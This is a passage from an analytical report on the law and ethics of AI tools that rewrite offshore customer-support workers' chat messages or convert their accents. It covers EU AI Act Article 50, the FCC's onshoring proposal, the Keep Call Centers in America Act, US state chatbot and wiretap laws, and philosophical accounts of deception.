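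A call with accent conversion might be covered, though. The Commission says that reducing noise or adjusting the volume of a radio broadcast doesn't create a deep fake if the speakers' words and "their way of speaking" stay the same. Accent conversion changes the way someone speaks. A company could reply that the caller still hears a real worker's words and the software only makes them clearer. The guidelines don't discuss accents, so the answer would probably depend on whether callers were misled about whose natural speech they were hearing.

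If accent conversion counts, a company that used it on calls to Dublin would have to tell callers by the start of the call, but it could replace all of its workers' Indian English in chats without telling anyone. This seems backwards for a customer with a late parcel, because rewriting could change what the worker promised, which would matter more to the customer than a different accent.

### When the worker is outside the Union

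The AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the AI's output inside it, so a company can't avoid Article 50 by locating its support desk in Manila. The European Commission makes an allowance for uses that a foreign provider couldn't foresee, so a chat opened by an American customer on holiday in Rome shouldn't by itself bring an American vendor under the rules. That allowance doesn't cover a support desk that serves Irish customers every day.

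If a retailer in Dublin hires a contractor in Manila that uses a rewriter from a vendor in California, the vendor is the provider and has the duties under Articles 50(1) and 50(2). If the contractor retrains the vendor's system on its own examples and runs the result under its own name, the contractor becomes the provider of the new system. The same applies if it builds a rewriter around a free, openly available small language model. Whoever released that model has no duty under Article 50 if the model was only a component, but the contractor's finished rewriter isn't exempt just because it contains a free model.

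The deployer is whoever decides to use the rewriter and controls how it is used. This is the contractor if the retailer only buys hours of chat support and lets the contractor choose the tools. If the retailer orders the contractor to use the rewriter and controls how, the retailer is probably the deployer. The individual worker isn't a deployer, so a worker who sends a bad rewrite doesn't break Article 50.

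For ordinary support chats, however, it makes little difference who the deployer is, because the deployer's duties under Article 50 concern biometric systems, deep fakes and published text. The retailer deals with the customer and could most easily add a disclosure to the chat window, but Article 50 does not require it to do so unless it is also the provider.

Tools on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking duty, but they got no extra time to comply with the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure.

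### Misleading customers is a separate offence

A company whose rewriter complies with Article 50 can still break consumer law. The European Commission stresses that the AI Act doesn't replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids companies to mislead consumers by what they say or leave out. An omission is misleading if the average consumer needs the missing information to make a decision, such as whether to buy something or cancel an order, and is likely to decide differently without it.

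That test suits rewritten chat better than the AI Act does, because it depends on the effect on the customer rather than on the technology. Hardly anyone would cancel an order because software had corrected a comma, so a company needn't mention version A. Version C could well change a decision. A customer who needs the parcel by Tuesday might keep the order because of the promise, but would have gone to another shop if told "it should arrive". The problem is the false promise, and a notice about AI wouldn't fix it. The retailer presumably couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the model, since the message went out in the retailer's name.

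Consumer law might also apply to the worker's location, which Article 50 does not cover. If European customers changed what they bought when they learned that a call centre was offshore, as most Americans in the BenchmarkPortal survey said they would, a regulator could argue that a shop should tell people where its support staff are before they buy. That argument would be hard to win on survey answers alone. A remark like the one about the bank holiday in version D is riskier for the company than saying nothing, because it suggests that the worker is nearby, but the regulator would still have to show that the suggestion was likely to affect a customer's decision.

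Another law, the Consumer Rights Directive, requires traders to describe the main characteristics of what they sell before the customer is bound by a contract. The Commission says this can include AI when the service depends on it, as with a companion app. A rewriter wouldn't normally qualify, because customers don't usually buy a product for the wording of the seller's chat messages. It could qualify if the company sold human attention, for example through a premium plan that promised "personal replies from our team" while workers approved messages that a model had composed.

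If the rewriting tool sends chats to another company's servers, data-protection law also entitles customers to information about who receives their personal data.

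## United States proposals and laws on offshore and AI-assisted support

The United States has no federal law like the European Union's Article 50. Its regulators and legislators have worried more about where support workers are than about whether software helps them write. A current proposal would require phone companies to show that their foreign support workers know American English. A shop that rewrites its workers' chats mainly has to obey general laws against deception and wiretapping.

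### What the FCC proposed

On March 26, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone, cable and satellite television companies, voted to propose limits on those companies' foreign call centres. All three commissioners, including the only Democrat, voted in favour, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*. The chairman, Brendan Carr, complained of "confusing service, delayed support, and even security risks" in his *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026).

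Under the proposal, *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), a company with support workers abroad would have to:

- make sure those workers are proficient in spoken and written American Standard English
- tell customers at the start of each call that the worker is outside the United States
- transfer the call to a worker in the United States if the customer asks
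- keep the share of calls handled abroad below a fixed percentage
- have workers in the United States handle anything that involves passwords, bank details or similar information
- avoid call centres in "foreign adversary" countries such as China
- report to the FCC on how well it complies.

The FCC left the percentage blank in its draft rules. It asked whether 30% would be appropriate, so that figure is only an example.

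A worker might have to name the country and then say, "You have the right to have this call transferred". The FCC gives two reasons for this location disclosure. Customers who know that a call centre is abroad can refuse to give sensitive information, and those who want to support American jobs can see which companies do. The second reason applies even when customers are happy with the service.

The FCC also compared average annual pay for customer service workers, which is $2,904 in India and $5,115 in the Philippines, according to the job site Indeed. The US average is $66,809 according to Indeed and $46,372 according to the government. An American worker therefore earns about 16 to 23 times as much as an Indian one, which gives companies a strong reason to keep the work abroad and make the workers' English sound right.

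### How much of it covers chat

Most of the draft rules are about phone calls. The duties to disclose the location and transfer the customer apply to each "call", and so does the percentage limit. The rule about passwords and bank details also covers emails, texts and online chats. The English rule applies to any "customer representatives" abroad, which could include people who only answer chats, although the FCC's explanation refers to "calling staff".

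Under the proposed rules as drafted, a customer who opened a chat with a phone company about a bill would not learn where the worker was. If the customer then needed a password reset, the company would have to transfer the chat to a worker in the United States. The FCC asked whether all of its proposed rules should apply to chats, texts and emails, and whether its concerns about English and data security are the same in those channels.

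The FCC asks much less about AI. It says it isn't seeking comments on regulating AI specifically, but it invites companies to suggest cheaper alternatives to its rules, including ones that use AI. It also asks whether AI that works alongside human workers could save money. None of its questions concerns software that rewrites a worker's English or changes a worker's accent. A phone company could still propose rewriting software as an alternative to the English rule, but the FCC hasn't indicated whether it would accept it.

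### Would a rewriter make a worker proficient?

The FCC describes American Standard English as the formal English of American schools and businesses. It lists foreign workers' regional vocabulary among the problems it wants to solve, so a worker could be marked down for correct Indian English, and perhaps for British spellings such as "colour". The rule wouldn't apply to workers in the United States, however badly they write.

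On the plainest reading, an AI rewriter would not help a worker meet this standard. The company must ensure that its workers are themselves proficient in written English, and someone who needs software to write a clear sentence isn't proficient.

A company could reply that the FCC wants workers to be proficient only so that they and customers understand each other. If the customer reads "We have moved your appointment to Tuesday", it hardly matters that the worker typed "preponed". The success of this argument would depend on how the FCC measures compliance, which it has not decided.

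| Possible measure | What it would assess | Would a rewriter help? |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker passes an English test | The worker's own English | No, if workers take the test without it |
| The call centre reaches an average test score | The workers' English as a group | No, though strong writers could make up for weak ones |
| Few customers complain or ask for a transfer | The customer's experience | Yes, if it makes messages clearer |

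The FCC mentions established tests such as TOEFL, which universities use, and TOEIC, which is designed for workplaces. Tests like these would favour the plain reading. Judging workers' English by customer complaints would favour the company, but it would count slow refunds against workers and give them credit for sentences they didn't write.

If an inspector read a sample of sent messages, the cheapest way for a company to pass would be to install an automatic rewriter, and the inspector would then be assessing the software's English. To assess the workers, the inspector would need their original drafts, which few companies are obliged to keep. In *Press 1 for America*, the law firm Steptoe calls the English standard subjective and difficult to audit, even without considering rewriters.

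Even a perfect rewriter would meet only part of the FCC's standard, which also covers spoken English and understanding the customer. The FCC says good service depends on grasping tone, idioms and cultural expectations. For example, a customer might write, "Great, another outage, you guys are on a roll." A worker who mistook the sarcasm for praise could send an inappropriately cheerful reply, even in flawless American English.

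The FCC's rules for relay services offer a better model. These services employ people to pass messages between people with hearing or speech disabilities and other callers, and the FCC requires these employees to be competent in typing, grammar and spelling. It has also promoted direct video calls in sign language because it thinks communication is clearest when people share a language and culture. By the same reasoning, it would probably consider an AI rewriter second best. But it allows competent relay services, and it could treat rewriters similarly by testing how often they change the meaning of a message, instead of asking only about the support worker's English.

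### How companies and unions responded

Sharath Narayana, the chief executive of the accent-conversion company Sanas, criticised the plan in a statement quoted in Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative*. He says that clear communication, rather than the worker's location, solves customers' problems. He wants companies to focus on "removing the communication gaps", and Sanas sells software for that purpose. He also predicts that the cost of American workers will push companies towards automation.

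The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, also fears automation but wants more regulation. In its statement on the proposal, it calls the FCC's approach insufficient and says AI threatens the same jobs that offshoring does. The union wants customers to have a right to a human representative and Congress to pass a law that covers more industries. The FCC's proposal would apply only to communications companies, not to Amazon, airlines or banks.

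The union has identified a gap in the draft rules. They would let a customer who reaches a person in Manila ask for someone in the United States, but not a customer who reaches a chatbot, because a chatbot isn't a foreign worker. A phone company could avoid the cap, the English standard and the disclosure requirement by replacing its workers in Manila with software, even though its customers might prefer the workers.

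INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2026), which represent communications companies, oppose the English standard, saying the market already enforces one. Many offshore call centres require workers to reach B2, an upper-intermediate level on a European scale. Some also hold office activities around March Madness, the college basketball tournament, and encourage workers to learn about American football teams. Indian call centres taught similar things more than twenty years ago. B2 is a sensible level for most support work, but people at B2 still make mistakes, and the scale doesn't measure whether they write American English.

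The two groups also say that location disclosures and transfers would make customers wait longer. They instead suggest a voluntary framework, or protection from liability, for companies that are open about their use of AI. A notice about AI would be useful to customers who wanted to know why a worker's messages read so smoothly, but it wouldn't tell them where the team is.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business federation, asked the FCC to withdraw the proposal. It points out that the FCC's satisfaction surveys cover call centres in general, and that people who file complaints are dissatisfied by definition. The criticism is fair, because neither the surveys nor the complaints show that foreign call centres do worse than American ones. The Chamber gives no figures for its own claim that overseas workers resolve problems at least as well as American workers.

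Much of the opposition is about cost. *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC* (Crenshaw, 2026) cites an estimate by CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. It found that wireless companies could spend over $6.3 billion in the first three years, and over $1.8 billion in each later year, if they had to handle 70% of calls in the United States. CTIA represents the companies that would pay, and its estimate is for the cap on offshore calls. Telling customers where a worker is would cost far less, apart from the transfers it prompted.

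Retailers also objected, although the proposal doesn't directly cover them. The National Retail Federation told the FCC that good service is possible from any location, according to Customer Experience Dive. Retailers had some reason to worry, because the FCC asked whether its control over American phone numbers would let it regulate any business that uses one. A chat on a shop's website doesn't need a phone number, so the FCC could not easily regulate it on that basis.

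Some groups did support the FCC. FDD, a national security think tank, wants companies to tell customers every time someone abroad handles a call (FDD, 2026).

### Can the FCC do this?

Crenshaw, who works for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, says that no supporter of the rules seriously defended the FCC's legal authority to make them. He took part in the debate he is summarising, but the legal objection is serious. The FCC relies mainly on its power to stop "unjust or unreasonable" practices by phone companies. The Chamber argues that this power covers practices related to prices, not choices about where to employ people. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret such laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

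The FCC's position may be even weaker for chats. Another law it cites protects information about customers' phone use and bills, and INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance argue that this law gives the FCC no power over support by text, email or chatbot. The FCC may have a stronger case for cable companies, because Congress told it to set customer service standards for them, including for "communications between the cable operator and the subscriber". Those words seem broad enough to include chats, though the Chamber says they don't authorise these rules.

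The companies also object on free-speech grounds, because the government would be forcing them to say something. Courts tend to be more tolerant of rules that require short factual statements, such as "This call is being answered in the Philippines." A rule on which variety of English workers must use might be harder to defend.

The FCC originally set deadlines of May 26, 2026, for comments and June 22 for replies. The Chamber's last filing is dated June 29. At that point none of the proposals was in force, and the FCC still had to decide which to adopt.

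### A bill that mentions both location and AI

In Congress, Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced a broader bill, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), on July 29, 2025. It would apply to businesses in nearly every industry. It would cover chats as well as calls, because it defines customer service communications to include writing sent by wire.

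If anyone answering a chat was outside the United States, every worker who took part would have to disclose their physical location at the start. Workers abroad would also have to say that the customer could ask for someone in the United States. A worker abroad could skip both disclosures if the customer had started the conversation and knew, or should have known, where the worker was. Companies might try to use that exception by mentioning their foreign offices somewhere on a website, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have to decide whether that was enough.

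The bill has a separate rule for AI. A business that "uses artificial intelligence for customer service communication" would have to say so at the start and offer a transfer to a human in the United States. The bill defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a language model that rewrites a worker's draft fits that definition. Read literally, the rule would cover human workers who use a rewriter as well as chatbots, whether the workers are in Manila or Ohio.

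The literal reading produces strange results. The company would have to say that "a nonhuman, artificial intelligence or machine" was being used, which would make many customers think they were talking to a chatbot. It would then have to offer the Ohio worker's customer a transfer to a human in the United States, although the customer would already be talking to one. The same reading might even require a notice for modern spell-checking software. These results suggest that the senators were thinking of chatbots. The FCC also understands the bill that way, describing the rule as applying when a consumer "is communicating with" AI, but Senator Gallego's office uses the broader phrase "if AI is being used".

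The FTC would have a year to write detailed regulations, which could settle whether software that edits a human's message counts. A company that broke the rules would face the same enforcement as one that broke an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices.

The bill would also penalise offshoring itself. An employer that moved a call centre abroad, or at least 30% of its work, would have to give the government 120 days' notice and would go on a public list for up to five years. Companies on the list would generally lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. The bill would therefore burden a company planning to open a new call centre in Manila more than one that only wanted to tell customers about an existing one there.

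The CWA supports the bill, which has made little progress. It was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. The House version went to four committees. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't pass by early January 2027.

### State laws on chatbots

Utah, Maine and California already require businesses to disclose chatbots, with the aim of stopping people from mistaking software for a person. When AI rewrites the English of a support worker in Manila, the customer is still right to think that there is a person at the other end of the chat.

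| State | When the law applies | Does it cover a worker who uses a rewriter? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | The customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or AI | Probably not |
| Maine (2025) | A chatbot or other technology could make a reasonable customer think they are dealing with a human | Probably not, unless the human's role is only nominal |
| California (2018) | A bot hides what it is in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote | No |

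Utah's general disclosure rule for businesses applies only when a customer asks about AI. The law defines generative AI partly by its "limited or no human oversight", which seems to exclude a rewriter whose output the worker approves. A rewriter that works automatically gets less oversight, but the law covers systems that simulate conversation, and a worker using a rewriter is still the one talking with the customer.

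A worker in Manila who is asked "Are you a bot?" can therefore truthfully answer no. "Did AI write this?" is harder to answer, and an automatic rewriter could make an honest answer false. The worker might type, "I write it myself but the computer is fixing my grammar," and the model might shorten this to "I wrote this message myself." If a statement like this broke Utah's consumer protection rules, the business couldn't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement.

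Maine's law is broader because it covers chatbots and "any other computer technology". It forbids businesses from using these in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human, unless the business clearly tells them that they aren't. That notice would be false in a chat with a worker who uses a rewriter. But if one worker supervises forty chats and clicks to approve whatever the model composes, the customer is barely dealing with a human, and a court could reasonably find that the law applies.

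California's bot law defines a bot as an online account that acts with almost no human involvement, and it applies only when there is an intention to deceive. The law clearly does not cover a support worker who types every draft.

Another California law regulates the text itself. Since 2025, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed health worker has read and reviewed the message. A similar law for customer support would cover messages that a model wrote and nobody checked, even if they were sent under a worker's name. Like Article 50, it wouldn't require companies to tell customers about AI use when a worker had reviewed the message, and it would have to specify how careful that review must be. The health law doesn't apply to administrative matters such as appointments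 and bills, which are closer to what a support desk handles.

### When silence is deceptive

The FTC can act against deception in most industries, even without a chatbot law. It generally can't regulate phone companies when they act as common carriers (businesses that must serve everyone), but it can pursue an online shop that misleads its customers.

The FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* sets out a three-part test. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers. The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

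False statements are the easiest cases to judge. If an AI rewriter turns a worker's predicted delivery date into a promise, the shop has made a claim it can't support, and delivery dates affect what people buy. It makes no difference whether a model or a careless worker introduced the error, although the FTC would be more likely to act if it happened thousands of times.

In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors whose fuel caps could spray hot fuel, the FTC distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A seller tells a half-truth by saying something that is misleading without a further fact. A seller makes a pure omission by saying nothing on a subject when the circumstances give that silence no particular meaning. The FTC decided not to treat pure omissions as deceptive, because consumers have mistaken beliefs about many things that sellers never mention. It can still act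 against a pure omission as an unfair practice, but it must show substantial harm, as it did with the tractors.

If software corrects a worker's grammar and the chat window shows only the worker's name and messages, not mentioning the software is probably a pure omission. People have used spell-checkers for decades, and few would take a correctly spelled message as a promise that nobody had used one. But if the shop advertises "real people, no AI", it is making a claim about how it provides support, and using an AI rewriter would make that claim at least a half-truth. A premium service that promises "personal replies" would run a similar risk if its workers mostly approved replies that a model had written.

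The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. The experiments on AI disclosure don't establish that customers need to know when support chats are rewritten, because they didn't test whether a shop's customers would cancel an order after learning that software had corrected a worker's English. A company that ran such a test and hid the result would be in a worse position than one that had never run it.

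The evidence about location is stronger. Most American consumers in the BenchmarkPortal survey said learning about an offshore call centre would change their buying behaviour. The FCC also thinks customers might withhold sensitive information if they knew a worker was abroad. Arguing that these customers are prejudiced or wrong about the quality of foreign support wouldn't necessarily help a company. In a 1934 case about companies that sold yellow pine as "white pine", the Supreme Court held that buyers are entitled to what they choose, even if they choose on a whim or out of ignorance.

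But a preference doesn't make every omission deceptive. The timber companies had used a false name, whereas a shop that never mentions its workers' location has made no claim about it. Locale adjustment weakens this defence because the shop has made its workers sound American. If the software also adds "Happy Fourth of July from all of us here!", a reasonable customer could conclude that the worker is in the United States. The FTC would have a plausible case against that message, but a much weaker one against changing "prepone" to "move up", which helps customers understand even if it also hides where the worker is.

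### When the AI vendor is listening

California's wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, bars outsiders from reading or listening to a private communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving that they lost any money, so 10,000 unlawful chats could cost $50 million.

The law doesn't stop a company from reading messages that customers send to it, but there is a dispute about whether the company's software vendor counts as an outsider. The vendor isn't one if its software is only a tool, like a tape recorder on the company's desk, but it looks more like an eavesdropper if it can use the conversation for its own purposes.

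In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google over its call-centre software. They said the software transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the human workers who answered them, so the case is unusually close to AI-assisted chat. Google replied that it was only supplying a tool, and that its terms stopped it from training its models on the calls without its clients' permission. In February 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She held that the callers only had to allege at that stage that Google was capable of using their conversations to improve its own products, whether or not it did so.

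Eliza Taylor, the plaintiff in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza. An AI assistant run by the company ConverseNow took her order, name, address and card number. She alleged that ConverseNow used callers' conversations to improve its own systems. In August 2025, another federal judge in California let her case go ahead.

Neither ruling found that a company had broken the law, and other judges have asked whether a vendor actually used the conversation, which is harder to prove. In July 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for the shoe company Converse (unrelated to ConverseNow) in a customer's lawsuit over its website chat, which ran on Salesforce's software. The court found no evidence that Salesforce had read the customer's messages in transit.

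The legal risk of a rewriting tool depends largely on what text it receives. A tool that reads the whole chat for context sends the customer's own words to the vendor, as in *Ambriz*. A tool that receives only the worker's draft is safer, because the customer didn't write the draft and the worker hasn't yet sent it. Masking names and card numbers protects customers in either case, but it doesn't remove the legal issue, because the rest of the message is still a communication.

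A support desk could solve the problem by getting customers' consent through a notice before the chat begins, such as "Another company's software reads this chat and edits our replies." The more familiar "We may record this chat for quality purposes" doesn't mention an outside company, so a customer could argue that they never agreed to let one read the chat. The wiretap law may therefore give companies a stronger financial reason to disclose a cloud rewriter than any of the AI laws do, although a notice written to obtain consent might only identify who reads the chat, without mentioning the editing.

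A small language model could make even that notice unnecessary. If the model runs on the worker's computer or the support company's own server, and the vendor receives nothing, no outsider is capable of using the conversation. However, some "local" software still sends error reports or samples of text to its maker, and a vendor that can switch on such reports later might still count as capable. A vendor's promise to delete chats immediately is weaker protection than never receiving them, because a vendor that processes a chat for even a second has had the chance to read it.

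## Whether undisclosed rewriting wrongs customers or workers

Most companies can legally rewrite their workers' chat messages without telling anyone, but doing so might still deceive customers, or mistreat workers by changing what they say. These are separate complaints, since a worker could gladly use a rewriter that misleads customers, or hate one that customers know all about.

### Lying, misleading and saying nothing

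*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. Indian call-centre workers who told Americans they were students in Salt Lake City were lying. Managers who set up their chat software to add "I'm here in Leeds" to messages from Pune would also be lying to customers, even though no worker typed the words.

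On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something you know or believe to be false. A person can do this without making any statement, such as by wearing a police uniform to pose as an officer, or by paltering, which means misleading someone with a true statement. Suppose a customer in Leeds asks "Are you local?" and a worker in Pune checks the forecast and replies, "It's been pouring in Leeds all morning." The reply is true but meant to mislead. The encyclopedia's examples of deception also include telling the truth in a faked accent, and locale adjustment can have a similar effect in writing.

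Philosophers disagree about whether hiding a fact is deception. Some think it only leaves a person ignorant, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Others, including Chisholm and Feehan, say that letting someone acquire or keep a false belief can be deception. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* gives a position in between, on which deliberately withholding information is deceptive if it leads the other person to a false conclusion.

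Most customers probably have no opinion about who fixed the grammar in a message about their parcel, so a company that doesn't mention its rewriting software leaves them uninformed but not mistaken. Its silence can contribute to a false belief, however, when a customer reads fluent British English and concludes that a worker abroad is in Britain.

### Three tests for the four messages

The worker in Pune typed, "Kindly revert with your order number. We will prepone the delivery, it should reach by Tuesday." To judge what the model did to this draft, it helps to ask whether the customer forms a false belief, whether anyone intended that, and whether the truth would change what the customer does. In Roche (2026), *What Article 50 of the EU AI Act Means*, the marketing specialist Islam Gouda proposes a question similar to the third, which is whether knowing about the AI would "reasonably change"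 how a customer interprets, trusts or responds to an interaction.

| Version | False belief? | Intended? | Would the truth change what the customer does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the punctuation | At most, that the worker punctuates well | No | No |
| B: uses British English | Perhaps that the worker is in Britain | Depends on the company's purpose | For some customers |
| C: turns the prediction into a promise | Yes, that the parcel is certain to come on Tuesday | Usually not | Yes |
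| D: adds the bank holiday and the weather | Probably, that the worker is in Britain | Yes, if the company told the model to sound local | For some customers |

Version A wrongs nobody. Version D is deceptive if the company wanted its workers to seem British. If the company only asked the model to be friendly and the model added a remark about the bank holiday, the remark is an accident, but the company should stop such remarks once it finds out.

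Version C could do the most harm even though nobody lied. The worker typed a prediction, and the managers presumably didn't want to make a promise they couldn't keep. A customer who takes Tuesday off for nothing can still fairly complain, because the company was careless with a message it sent in its own name.

Carelessness can also become deception. On one definition in the encyclopedia, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe deceives a woman if he convinces her it is safe and it turns out to be dangerous. Managers are in much the same position if they have seen the rewriter turn hundreds of predictions into promises and leave it on without checking it. So is a worker who notices "will" in the preview and sends it anyway to save time.

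Version B is the hardest to judge because the company's purpose matters. If the software replaces "revert" and "prepone", which customers misunderstand, but leaves "do the needful" alone, the company is probably trying to be clear. If the software removes every trace of Indian English and the company also forbids workers to name their country, the company is probably trying to hide where the workers are.

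However, someone in Pune who had learned British English could write version B without software, and few people would call that deceptive, even though a customer might wrongly assume the writer was in Britain. Using the customer's variety of English is therefore not a claim about location, whether a person or software produces it. It becomes part of a deception when the company uses it to mislead customers, for example by also adding a British alias or dodging the question "Where are you?"

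### Spell-checkers, interpreters, scripts and ghostwriters

People on both sides compare rewriting with older kinds of help. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) offers a way to sort these comparisons. Its title refers to communication between people in which a computer system modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. The paper compares such systems on dimensions including magnitude, which is how much the system changes, and autonomy, which is how far it acts without the sender's supervision.

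Spell-checkers make very small changes. Hancock and colleagues think it would be absurd to require a notice on every auto-corrected message, and this is a good reason not to put one on version A. Readers also know that spell-checkers exist. If rewriters become as familiar, customers may assume that software has polished any message from a company. But a spell-checker doesn't turn predictions into promises, so the comparison fails for version C.

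An interpreter changes every word, and people accept this because they know the interpreter is there. A tourist who hears through an interpreter that a bus "will" come at noon can ask whether the driver really said that, but she wouldn't know to ask if the interpreter were hidden. Hancock and colleagues note that translated text often carries a disclaimer so that readers can attribute strange phrases to the software instead of the writer. The comparison with interpreting favours telling customers about automatic rewriting, particularly when the changes are large.

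The best comparison for those who oppose telling customers is a company script. Customers know that "We value your business" comes from a manager, and they don't feel deceived when a worker pastes it into a chat, because the worker is speaking for the company. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes something similar in schools, where a teacher who uses AI to write to parents speaks for the school and remains accountable for the assessment in the message. But a manager approves a script once, before anyone uses it, whereas an automatic rewriter produces new wording for every message, which may reach the customer before anyone at the company has read it.

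Ghostwriting is a fair comparison when workers review the rewritten message, because a politician who delivers a ghostwritten speech has at least read it and chosen to say it. The comparison doesn't fit automatic rewriting, because the worker never sees the rewritten message. Ghostwriting is also less acceptable when readers treat the words as evidence of the sender's feelings. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people regard messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. This matters more in a message of sympathy than in one about a delivery date, where it hardly matters.

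Hancock and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate more AI help in business, where they expect others to present themselves strategically, than in romantic relationships. Support chats are closer to business, although a customer asking for help is more trusting than a buyer haggling over a price.

### The case for saying nothing

Companies can say that rewriting makes messages clearer, that it protects workers from prejudice, and that customers have no interest in it. Rewriting often does make messages clearer, which is a reason to do it, but that does not justify hiding it. A customer can read "We will bring the delivery forward" just as easily beneath a short notice that the message was rewritten.

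The second claim wrongly equates disclosing the software with disclosing the worker's location. A notice about software doesn't reveal to a racist customer that the worker is Filipino, though a suspicious customer might guess that staff who need such software are foreign. The company can make that guess less likely by using the same notice for all its workers, including native English speakers.

The claim that customers have no interest in who fixed the grammar is more persuasive, at least for version A. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 people in the United States one imaginary case in which someone had used AI to write, and asked whether the writer needed to disclose it. Some participants answered from the reader's perspective and others from the writer's.

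Readers were more likely to want disclosure when the writer used the AI's text almost unchanged, and less likely to when the writer had a definite goal and steered the AI towards it, or could have written something similar alone. The writer's effort made no detectable difference, which is surprising if people dislike AI help mainly because it saves effort. When the AI took the lead, writers' odds of thinking disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than readers'. When the writer steered the AI, the two groups differed little, judging by the study's figures.

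A support worker who has decided what to tell the customer is steering, which favours not disclosing the rewriting, but automatic rewriting sends the model's text unedited, which favours disclosure. A worker who writes English well could have written version A alone, while one who has never lived in Britain might not have managed version B. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Fang and colleagues asked about texts such as job applications, tutorials and stories, not support chats.

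### The case for telling customers

A rewriter can make workers seem to understand English better than they do, and a notice could encourage customers to write more plainly. Companies could object that the notice might make customers underestimate a worker who knows the refund system well and only misuses articles and commas. The notice should therefore describe the editing without suggesting that the worker is incompetent. "Software checks our spelling and wording" does that better than "Our staff use AI to communicate".

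Customers may also draw the wrong conclusion about the worker's location, but only location disclosure would correct that.

The fairest complaint is that a customer who doesn't know about the rewriter will hold the worker responsible for the promise in version C. Hancock and colleagues cite an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which people whose conversations about a task went badly held their partner significantly less responsible if AI had suggested replies. Hohenstein and Jung call the AI a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

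A notice could therefore protect workers from unfair blame, but it could also protect a careless worker who did promise Tuesday. The company should check a worker's draft before reducing their bonus.

### Is it good for workers to give way to prejudice?

Almost all the evidence on what workers want concerns accents. In an article on the website of the accent-conversion company Sanas, a support worker in the Philippines called Jay describes feeling "not useful" when customers asked for American staff. Jay felt that the barrier had gone once the software was on. Periatt (2026), in *What Agents Actually Think About Accent Translation Technology*, presents this as typical and argues that accent training is more invasive than the software because it makes workers suppress their own habits of speech. Sanas chose these quotations to sell its product, but there is no reason to doubt that some workers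 feel this relief.

*Sanas's AI White Voice*, a research project at the University of California, Los Angeles, raises the concern that automated assimilation will replace empathy as the default response to bias. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) also mentions the risk of reinforcing customers' biases against workers who speak differently. For example, a customer who thinks Filipinos give bad service could get excellent service from Manila every month without learning that the belief is wrong.

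Hancock and colleagues describe a similar effect with Just Not Sorry, a browser extension aimed at women that warns them when they write "sorry" or "I think". It may help one woman seem more confident, but it also promotes a blunter style as the right way to write. If most workers in Manila use a rewriter, the few who don't will stand out more, and customers may become less patient with them.

Davit Baghdasaryan, chief executive of the accent-software company Krisp, argues that bias and misunderstanding unfairly hold workers back, as McCann (2025) reports in *You Can Change Your Agent's Accents Using AI, but Should You?*. His argument is strongest when applied to one worker on one shift, because a worker in Pune can't end British prejudice before the next chat.

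Rewriting can therefore benefit an individual worker and harm workers as a group. The company's other policies affect which is greater. If it lets workers end abusive chats and leaves abusive customers' ratings out of their bonuses, workers who still choose to use the rewriter probably like what it does. If it counts those ratings in full, customers' prejudice lowers workers' bonuses, and it is hard to call the rewriter a benefit when it helps them avoid a loss the company's own policy creates. Hancock and colleagues mention the alternative of giving people other signs that someone is trustworthy. A support desk could show a worker's qualifications or record of solved problems, which would give customers a reason to trust the worker without hiding anything.

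### What workers can see, refuse and undo

Sanas says that more than 97% of workers keep its software on when they have a choice. Periatt doesn't say how many workers that covers or how they were counted. Workers also can't hear the converted voice during a call, so they know what they are agreeing to mostly from customers' reactions. The article lists higher pay as a benefit, because take-home pay often depends on customer ratings. Workers who turn the software off may therefore earn less, so the 97% figure is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it seems.

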